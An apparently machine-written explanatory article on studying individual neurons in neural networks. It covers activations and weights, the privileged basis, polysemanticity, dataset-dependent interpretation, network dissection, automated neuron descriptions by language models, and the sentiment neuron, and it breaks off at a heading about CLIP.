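# Individual neurons and their connections as units of analysis in interpretability

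## What are activations and connection weights, and why study them?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output using many small arithmetic units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a separate number called a connection weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained network computes. One of their oldest methods is to study it at this lowest level, by finding which inputs make a given neuron's activation high and which other parts of the network its weights connect it to.

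A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them over very many examples until the outputs improve. The result is a long list of numbers with no explanation of what each one does. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that the hardware is well understood and the software is a known series of matrix multiplications, yet the purpose of an individual parameter (a weight or other learned number) is hard to determine when there are billions of them.

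### The arithmetic of a neuron

A neuron with n inputs computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a learned constant called the bias, and f is the nonlinear function. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without some such function, extra layers would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

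Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small example with no bias. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the first neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606. They add up to 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum on the same inputs is about −3.02, so ReLU makes its activation zero.

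Much of the early work on neurons was done on image networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories and whose neurons all work as described above, with ReLU. Activity in one neuron excites a later neuron if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. InceptionV1 is convolutional, which means it applies the same weights at every position in the image, so the link between two neurons is often a small grid of numbers, one for each relative position. For the neurons that detect curves, the grid is five by five. Some researchers call the whole repeated unit a neuron, while others call it a channel and keep "neuron" for the unit at one position.

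Neurons are harder to locate in a language model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a running sum. The sum starts as a learned vector for the token. Each block of the transformer then adds the output of an attention layer and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call a feed-forward layer. The attention layer has parallel units, called attention heads, that carry information from one token position to another. The MLP layer handles each position separately.

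The neurons are in the middle of the MLP layer. The layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of input weights, which gives one sum per neuron, and applies the nonlinearity to each sum separately. It then multiplies the resulting activations by a matrix of output weights to get back to the width of the stream. Each neuron therefore has a list of input weights, which determine when it activates, and a list of output weights, which form a vector that the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by its activation. Researchers describe these two multiplications as the neuron "reading from" and "writing to" the stream.

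An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. If the stream has d dimensions, each of the layer's two weight matrices holds 4d² numbers, for a total of 8d². The matrices of a standard attention layer hold about 4d² in total, so MLP layers make up two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Many recent models use a gated version of this layer, which Shazeer (2020) proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Here each neuron has two lists of input weights, g and u, and its activation is a product:

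a = f(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the residual stream and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual names for the three matrices: gate projection, up projection and, for the output weights, down projection. When f is the Swish function the layer is a SwiGLU layer, the form that the model families PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen adopted, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). Swish behaves like a softened ReLU. If the gate sum is 2, Swish gives about 1.76; an up sum of 3 then makes the activation 5.3, and an up sum of −3 makes it −5.3. If the gate sum is strongly negative, the activation stays close to zero for any ordinary up sum.

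Researchers commonly count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) do in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of methods for labelling the parts of language models. This is sensible for ReLU neurons but not for gated ones. Reversing the sign of all of a gated neuron's up weights and output weights changes the sign of its activation on every input, but the two reversals cancel, so the model behaves as before. Which side of a gated neuron is positive is therefore an arbitrary result of training, and strongly negative activations deserve as much attention as strongly positive ones. For this reason, some researchers interpret the two sides, or poles, separately.

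### What stays fixed and what changes

After training, the weights are the same for every input, but the model computes new activations each time it runs, one per neuron per token position. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 MLP neurons, so a text of a thousand tokens produces about 307 million MLP activations.

Weights are evidence about how a neuron would respond to any input, including untested ones, but a large weight has little effect if the value it multiplies is always near zero. Activations show what a neuron did, but only on the inputs that were run. In transformers, no single stored number connects a neuron in layer 3 to one in layer 9. Their direct connection is the dot product of the first neuron's output weights and the second neuron's input weights. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, each neuron has such a connection to every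 neuron in every later layer.

In a diagram of a network's computation, a node is any unit shown as a point. Some researchers draw a whole attention head or a whole MLP layer as one node. Each MLP node then contains thousands of neurons that the diagram doesn't show. An attention head contains no MLP neurons, but it has its own weights and activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw diagrams in which a node can be a single neuron, and they count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. A single-neuron node consists only of an activation and two or three lists of weights.

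The lines between nodes also represent different things in different papers. A circuit is a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. In Olah and colleagues' circuits, the lines are the weights, which are the same for every image, while in Arora and colleagues' circuits, a line represents one node's causal influence on another, which can differ from one sentence to the next.

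### Reasons for working at this level

One reason to study such small units is that knowing which larger component matters for a behaviour doesn't explain what that component does. If MLP layer 20 matters, for example, it might be supplying a fact, applying a rule of grammar, or doing both and several other things. An explanation of a language model also can't easily leave out the MLP layers, because they hold a large share of the parameters. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021 about their own analysis, which covered small transformers without MLP layers.

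Artificial neurons are also very easy to experiment on. A researcher can record every activation exactly, change any one of them, and run the rest of the network from that point on the same input as many times as they like. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain, because an electrode records only a small sample of cells and the brain is never in quite the same state each time it is shown a picture. However, a researcher who knows that a neuron's activation is 0.666 still doesn't know what the neuron is for.

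Researchers also hope that studying smaller units will separate functions that are mixed together in larger ones. Suppose a layer helps both to recall capital cities and to make verbs agree with their subjects. Switching off the whole layer damages both abilities, so the experiment cannot distinguish them, but switching off the right fifty neurons might damage only one. Olah and colleagues compare the move to smaller units to the invention of the microscope, which they say led to a new kind of inquiry rather than just more careful zoology. In InceptionV1, they traced a car detector back to detectors for wheels and windows, a structure that no description in terms of whole layers would reveal.

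However, dividing a network into smaller units separates two functions only if they rely on different units, and a network could in principle spread both across all the same neurons.

### Why neurons might be meaningful: the privileged basis

The activations of a layer form a vector, which we can describe in many ways. We can use the neuron basis and list the vector's value on each neuron, or we can rotate the axes and list its value along each new direction. Both lists carry the same information, so why should the directions that correspond to single neurons deserve more attention than any others?

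A model's architecture gives no special status to the individual coordinates of its residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output through another. If we rotate the stream by a matrix R, we can build the opposite rotation into every matrix that takes input from the stream and the same rotation into every matrix that adds to it. These changes cancel, so the model's outputs stay the same even though the coordinates are completely different. Normalization steps can make this slightly inexact.

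This manoeuvre fails in the MLP layer because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have sums of 1 and −1 before ReLU, which turns them into 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the sums become 1.41 and 0. ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The neuron axes are therefore special, because rotating them changes the function the layer computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and generally reserves the word "neuron" for directions that belong to one. Gated layers also have a privileged basis, because they multiply the two input sums neuron by neuron.

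Earlier studies that compared neurons with other units often used the MLP layer's output, taken after the down projection, where the coordinates are those of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down projection. When they tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suspect that the privileged basis is the cause. Their test sentences follow a few simple templates, so the exact factor may not carry over to ordinary text, but such a large difference suggests that some earlier studies drew conclusions about "neurons" from the wrong values.

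In real transformers, however, a few coordinates of the residual stream take on values up to twenty times larger than any other, which should not happen if all directions are alike. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and found 20 to 60 such coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer. When they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream. The paper tentatively attributes them to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the updates to each stored weight individually and so can single out the stored coordinates even where the architecture does not. The models performed just as well without the extreme coordinates, so the effect gives little reason to look for meaning in single coordinates of the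 stream.

A privileged basis gives a reason to expect that the things a network represents will line up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Elhage and colleagues had hoped in 2021 that MLP neurons would be readable for this reason. They reported that most were much harder to form hypotheses about than they had expected. The exceptions were some neurons about a twentieth of the way into the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

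### Features, and neurons with several meanings

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve, a dog's head or text in Arabic script. This definition is loose. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three versions and mostly used one that defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. That definition treats a neuron with a single meaning as the ideal case, but leaves open how often real networks have such neurons.

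Most researchers picture a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, with the feature's strength given by how far the activations extend along that direction. A feature that belongs to one neuron is the special case in which the direction lines up with that neuron's axis. A neuron is called monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated ones.

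A standard example of polysemanticity comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained a transformer with a single block and 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. Someone who sees only that this neuron is active cannot tell which of the four is present. Image networks have similar neurons. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rule out the possibility that it detects something cats and cars share, because images optimized to excite the neuron show eyes, whiskers and furry legs alongside shiny car fronts.

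Polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, make weights even harder to interpret than activations. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections between meanings, which nobody can examine separately. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, so they used sparse autoencoders to learn other directions to use instead. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

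The number of meanings a neuron has depends partly on how researchers describe it. For example, another neuron in the same small model responds to a mixture of languages other than English, which could count as a dozen features or as the single feature of not being English. The word "unrelated" in the definition leaves room for judgement, so two careful researchers could classify such a neuron differently.

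### Two older expectations

Both attitudes to the neuron are older than these networks. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, and found some that responded to a bar or edge at one particular angle and hardly at all to others. In 1972 Horace Barlow generalized from such findings in what he called a neuron doctrine for perception, which holds that what an animal perceives depends on the activity of a fairly small number of cells, each standing for something specific. The best-known later evidence is a 2005 study of cells in the human brain by Quiroga and colleagues. As Feucht and Bau retell it, one cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name, but not to other famous actors. They add that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote that study, has since come to doubt this line of work.

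The connectionists, who built small neural networks in the 1980s as models of the mind, mostly expected the opposite. Geoffrey Hinton argued for distributed representation, in which a concept is a pattern of activity across many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. On this view, it isn't strange for a unit to respond to both citations and Korean, and asking what the unit means by itself is the wrong question. Paul Smolensky also held that the concepts a network uses need not correspond to single units.

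Researchers who looked inside trained networks disagreed about whether individual neurons are interpretable. Szegedy and colleagues examined vision models in 2013 and, as *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* recounts, found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Seven years later, Olah and colleagues reported that thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons had persuaded them that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. Chris Olah also co-wrote the 2023 paper that abandoned the neuron as the natural unit for language models. Arora and colleagues, who open their 2026 paper by citing Smolensky, accept that concepts need not align with neurons but deny that this makes every description in terms of neurons uninterpretable. Others also continue to study neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery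 Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), for example, searches for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

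## How do researchers find out what a neuron responds to?

The simplest way is to look at the inputs that activate the neuron most. A researcher runs the network on a large collection of texts or images, records the neuron's activation on each, and examines the ten or twenty with the highest activations. If they all involve reptiles, the researcher hypothesizes that the neuron responds to reptiles. This method requires no labels or prior guess, and most more elaborate methods start from a similar list of top inputs.

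In a language model, a neuron has a separate activation for each token, so researchers usually rank passages by the neuron's highest activation in each and highlight the tokens on which it was active. If the model predicts the next token, only the highlighted token and those before it can have caused the activation. For a gated neuron, researchers need two lists of passages, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative.

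### When the meaning changes with the dataset

The list also depends on the collection of text it comes from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that turns sentences into vectors. When they gave it 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the final layer were questions about the meaning of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, the same neuron's top sentences began with a date and described historical events. On sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and missed the other two.

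Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators both found a shared property in the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in 20 of 25 cases, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. However, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets, and random directions in the same space produced patterns in 27 of 33 cases, about as often as neurons did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings have nearby vectors. The sentences farthest along any direction in one region are often close together, and so similar in meaning, even if the direction has no consistent meaning elsewhere. Differences between annotators also contributed, with one finding 1.6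 patterns per list and another fewer than 0.6.

The units in this study were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector at a special token before each sentence. These are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. The architecture gives such coordinates no special status, so it is unsurprising that random directions did equally well. The result doesn't show that random directions would do as well as MLP neurons. For any unit, though, a top-ten list from one kind of text can mislead, because it doesn't show what the unit responds to in other kinds.

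Some meanings did stay consistent across datasets. For pairs of a neuron and a common word, the team checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest fifth of the neuron's activations to the highest. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, but chance would produce far fewer pairs that did so.

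The paper advised testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives a partial reply for neurons that promote one particular next token, arguing that they are likely to behave consistently whatever the context. Its experiments also used The Pile, a corpus assembled from many smaller ones, and drew each set of prompts from at least two of them. The 2024 paper concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. A mixed corpus wouldn't help in that case, because all the top examples would come from the same part of it.

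### Synthesizing an input

Instead of searching for an input that activates a neuron strongly, a researcher can construct one. Feucht and Bau credit the idea to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed looking for

x* = the x that maximizes h(x), among all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

where x is an image, h(x) is the neuron's activation on it and ρ fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without that limit, the search could often raise the activation just by making every number bigger. The search starts from a random image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes the pixels accordingly, and repeats. On a network that recognized handwritten digits, Erhan found that early neurons gave lines and curves in particular positions, while late ones gave whole digits.

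Feature visualization, which optimizes an image to raise a neuron's activation, has a clear advantage over a list of the photographs that activate the neuron most. If those photographs all show dogs on grass, a researcher can't tell from them whether the neuron responds to the dogs or the grass. An optimized image contains grass only if grass, or something in its texture, raises the activation.

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert warn that optimizing an image to maximize a neuron's activation generally yields a single example that activates it very strongly, which may show only one facet of what the neuron responds to. They recommend methods that force the optimization to produce varied images. They also point out that real examples can show what activates a neuron weakly or moderately, which maximizing activation can't.

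Text is harder to optimize than images because a token cannot be adjusted in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. Poerner, Roth and Schütze found a way around this in 2018 and synthesized inputs for neurons in a small joint vision and language model. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applied the idea to BERT. Still, the large-scale studies of language-model neurons have relied on real text.

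### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

With both of these methods, a person has to decide what the examples have in common. In *Network Dissection* (2017), David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues replaced that judgement with a calculation for convolutional image networks. Their dataset, Broden, consists of images with individual pixels labelled for colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes.

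For each unit (here a channel), the method gathers the activations at every position in every image and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. The unit's activation map is coarser than the image, so the method enlarges it to the same size and then marks the pixels above the threshold. This gives a mask M of the places where the unit was strongly active. The method compares M with the set L of pixels that carry a given label, such as "dog", using a score called intersection over union:

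IoU = (number of pixels in both M and L) / (number of pixels in M, L or both)

with the pixels counted over the whole dataset. If M has 100 pixels, L has 150 and they share 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The unit takes the label with the highest score. It counts as a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04, the cut-off that *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports.

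A cut-off of 0.04 seems very low. Part of the reason is that the threshold leaves a unit active on only 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of pixels, the unit can score at most 0.5/5, or 0.1, even if it is never active outside the concept. But two regions of equal size reach 0.04 when they share less than 8% of their pixels, so a unit can be labelled a "dog detector" on a rather loose match.

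The matches are not accidental. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), though otherwise critical, notes that they get worse if one rotates the channels, as we should expect if the neuron axes are special. But only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. The paper also objects that a match doesn't show that the network uses the unit for that concept. Later work by Bau and colleagues partly answers this objection, since switching off a "snow" unit in a scene classifier made it 9–10% less accurate on ski resorts.

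The method's vocabulary is a more basic limit. If a unit responds to something people would recognize but Broden doesn't label, such as a style of lettering, the unit scores badly and looks uninterpretable, as *Network Dissection* warns. The problem is worse for language, where the list of things a neuron might respond to has no obvious end.

### Having one model explain another

A language model can write descriptions without a fixed list of concepts. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL. Their procedure has four steps:

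1. Collect text excerpts on which the neuron's activation is high.
2. Show some of these to GPT-4 as a list of tokens and activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description to a second copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, together with other excerpts but without the true activations. The simulator predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
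4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is the description's score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true values, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Suppose that the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and that the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists have a mean of 2. Subtracting it leaves −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 for the true values and −2, −2, 8, −2, −2 for the predictions. Multiplying these pairwise and adding up gives 60. The squares of the true deviations add up to 48 and those of the predicted ones to 80, so the correlation is

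60 / √(48 × 80) ≈ 0.97

This is close to perfect, but the description failed on one of the two tokens where the neuron was active. The formula gives most weight to values far from the mean, so a correct prediction for the strongest token outweighs the error. If the true values are 8, 2, 2, 2 and 0 and the simulator predicts 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the correlation is still 0.96, even though the description misses three of the four active tokens. A neuron whose description scores high on strong examples could therefore behave in almost any way at weaker activations.

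Even by this generous measure, most of the descriptions did badly, with an average score of 0.151. OpenAI's summary of the same title reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, that most of these neurons were "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's activations on them. They also improved when a more capable model wrote the descriptions.

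OpenAI also acknowledged that the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. A neuron active on full stops might prepare the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help to count sentences. Either way, it would get the same description and score.

### Testing the descriptions for errors

A few months later, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of OpenAI's descriptions. By their count, about 1,700 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, and they picked 300 of these neurons at random. They took each description to mean that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

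A description of what a neuron responds to can be wrong in two ways. It can give false positives, where text fits the description but the neuron is inactive, and false negatives, where the neuron is active on text the description doesn't cover. To find false positives, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fit the description. They checked the resulting test sets by hand and found over 95% of the sentences valid.

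The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fitted their descriptions (the precision), and only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the descriptions (the recall). For example, the neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Random pairings of neurons and descriptions did far worse, so the descriptions were informative. But OpenAI's score did not predict accuracy among these 300 neurons, as its correlation with the combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1.

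The paper explains how a bad description can get an excellent score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the description predicts them correctly. The mistaken inclusion of "2001" can lower the score only if at least one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

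Huang and colleagues arguably tested a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. A score of 0.8 was supposed to mean that a description accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", but the test counts any activation above zero, so descriptions that leave out weak activations score worse. This probably explains part of the low recall. It doesn't explain the low precision, which came from the neuron being completely inactive on text that should have activated it. Anyone who wants to use a neuron to detect a topic also needs the stronger claim to be true.

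The team also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers ran such tests on unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, usually replacing the activations of many neurons at once. Choosing the neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for those about numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better than either.

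This last comparison suggests that the layers contained neurons relevant to the tasks, but that the descriptions failed to pick them out. Huang and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that individual neurons are not the best unit of analysis, partly because they found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. They also blamed the vagueness of English. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". A description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" is hard to refute, because it is unclear whether the neuron has to respond to mozzarella, for example.

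### Describing every neuron in a larger model

In October 2024 Transluce, an AI research organization, published descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, kept the structure of OpenAI's method and improved most of its parts. They took excerpts from both web pages and a million chatbot conversations, which gives some protection against the illusion found in BERT. Because the model's neurons are gated, the researchers described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In some neurons the two have related meanings. One neuron's most positive activations were on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra", and its most negative were on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound.

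The largest improvement came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best. For each pole of each neuron, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidates, and a simulator scored them all. Among five sample candidates for one neuron in the last layer, "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and a list of word fragments, including "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. A single attempt could easily have given this neuron a useless description.

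GPT-4o-mini is cheap to run, but predicting activations for so many candidates with a large prompted model would have been too slow, so the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model only to predict activations from descriptions. The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

For comparison, one of the paper's authors spent six hours writing descriptions for 100 randomly chosen neurons. On fresh excerpts, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. The comparison somewhat favored the program, because it had 25 attempts per neuron while the human tried about three, and the simulator had learned from descriptions in the program's own style. When the team scored the same descriptions with a larger model that had not had this training, the averages fell to 0.38 and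 0.34. The program still scored higher, but the size of the drop shows that the scores depend heavily on which model makes the predictions. Feldhus and Kopf note more generally that a high score may reflect a good description or just a simulator that is good at spotting patterns.

For the same reason, we can't conclude from 0.61 and OpenAI's 0.151 that Llama's neurons are four times as interpretable as GPT-2's. The explainers, simulators and texts were all different. Transluce also scored each description on 20 top excerpts and five random ones, while OpenAI used five of each. With five random excerpts, the scoring is as unlikely as before to catch the "2001" error, so Huang and colleagues' criticism still applies to the higher scores. Choi and colleagues accept that their descriptions don't represent a neuron's behaviour over its full range, and report that early users needed a way to measure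 the descriptions' precision. Those users also found "bible" neurons that were active on non-biblical text.

### Looking below the strongest activations

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly are a tiny and unusual sample of what it does. Suppose a neuron is active on 10,000 tokens of a corpus, and its activation is about 9 on 100 of them and about 1 on the other 9,900. A list of the top hundred examples would show only the strong activations. But a neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so over the whole corpus the strong activations contribute about 900 units of that vector and the weak ones about 9,900.

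Choi and colleagues found that some of the neurons that contributed most to a behaviour had activations below the range their descriptions covered. For many other neurons, weak activations may be mostly noise and the model's behaviour may depend on the strong ones, but a researcher who has seen only the top of the range can't tell which neurons these are. A neuron may also respond to different things at different strengths, a possibility that Feldhus and Kopf recommend studying. To test a description, researchers can divide the neuron's range into bands, take examples from each, and check whether the description still fits in the lower ones.

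Sampling more widely also helps researchers find rare behaviours. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 texts and, for each neuron, kept the first 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation, rather than the 100 strongest. In one neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a second by almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, a random sample of 20 has about a one in three chance of including the second behaviour. Even if it does, a researcher who sees 19 of the 20 examples agree will probably stop looking.

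A hundred examples per neuron are too many to read, so Foote grouped them automatically. The method compares the separate products of input and weight that make up the neuron's sum, because two texts can reach the same sum from different products. With three inputs, the products might be 5, 0, 0 for one text and 0, 0, 5 for another, and both add up to 5. Foote treats each list of products as a vector and groups examples with similar vectors. On average, this gave tighter and better separated groups than comparing the inputs without the weights. One neuron in layer 7 had six groups, two of which concerned numbers of events. The 75% threshold still leaves out most of the activation range, though, so weak activations remain unexamined.

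### Giving a neuron several descriptions

If a neuron has several meanings, a single description has to leave some out or be vague enough to cover them all. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) therefore produces several descriptions. The system first has GPT-4o look at the text excerpts that activate the neuron most and write broad descriptions that include every plausible pattern. It then splits these into single conditions, such as "activates on the # symbol in code comments", and groups conditions with similar wording. Each group is supposed to stand for one meaning. The system takes one description from each group and tries to improve it for up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o receives the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight new ones, and the system uses a simulator to pick the best.

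Liu and colleagues tested this on four layers each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, using the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. The rounds of improvement raised the average score in all twelve layers, by between 0.05 and 0.10. For example, the average rose from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama and from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma. Neurons had about five groups on average in Llama and between 2 and 2.5 in the other models.

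The gain in score is weaker evidence than it appears. The only numerical comparison is with the same system without the rounds of improvement, and because those rounds keep the highest-scoring candidate, some increase was almost certain. Liu and colleagues compare their descriptions with those from Transluce's method only through examples, so the experiment doesn't show that several descriptions predict activations better than one good one. Very active neurons may also be unusual.

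The grouping sorts GPT-4o's sentences rather than the activations themselves, so two sentences that describe the same behaviour in different words can be counted as two meanings. The paper's examples suggest that this happens. Neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama receives three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a Missouri town with a university); names of towns with notable institutions; and names of towns anywhere in the world. Each description roughly includes the one before it, and Transluce's method had given the neuron a single description: names of particular American cities, often with a university nearby. The counts of two to five groups per neuron are therefore probably higher than the number of unrelated meanings these neurons have.

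## What kinds of neurons have been found?

Researchers have described neurons for sentiment, celebrities, single words, positions in a text, and languages. Most are named after the inputs that activate them, and a few after their effect on the output. The networks studied differ a great deal, and some of the older findings don't carry over directly to current models.

### The sentiment neuron

One of the best-known neurons in any language model predicts whether a review is positive or negative. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found it in a recurrent network, a design that transformers have since largely replaced. They trained the network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. It reads one character at a time and after each updates a stored state of 4,096 numbers, one per unit. They then trained a linear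 classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using this state, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The classifier used surprisingly few of the units, and one unit predicted sentiment very well by itself (OpenAI, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, 2017).

On IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values formed two separate clusters. A threshold on this value alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers held the unit at 1 or −1, the network generated mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, respectively, although one sample generated at −1 began "Great little item".

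Radford and colleagues took this to mean that the unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim by retraining the classifier without that unit among its inputs. Accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and on another set of film reviews it rose slightly. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most did better than a classifier using the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron is sufficient for a good classifier but not necessary, because much of the same information is available in other units. But the network ran unchanged in these tests, so the other units could have received that information from the sentiment neuron earlier in the review.

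When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network from scratch, a sentiment neuron appeared again, this time with high values for negative reviews, so the original was probably not an accident of one training run. The neuron is less general than its name suggests, since OpenAI reported that the model did worse as text became less like a review. It is still unclear why the network put so much information about sentiment into one unit while also spreading it over many others.

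### Neurons for people and ideas in CLIP

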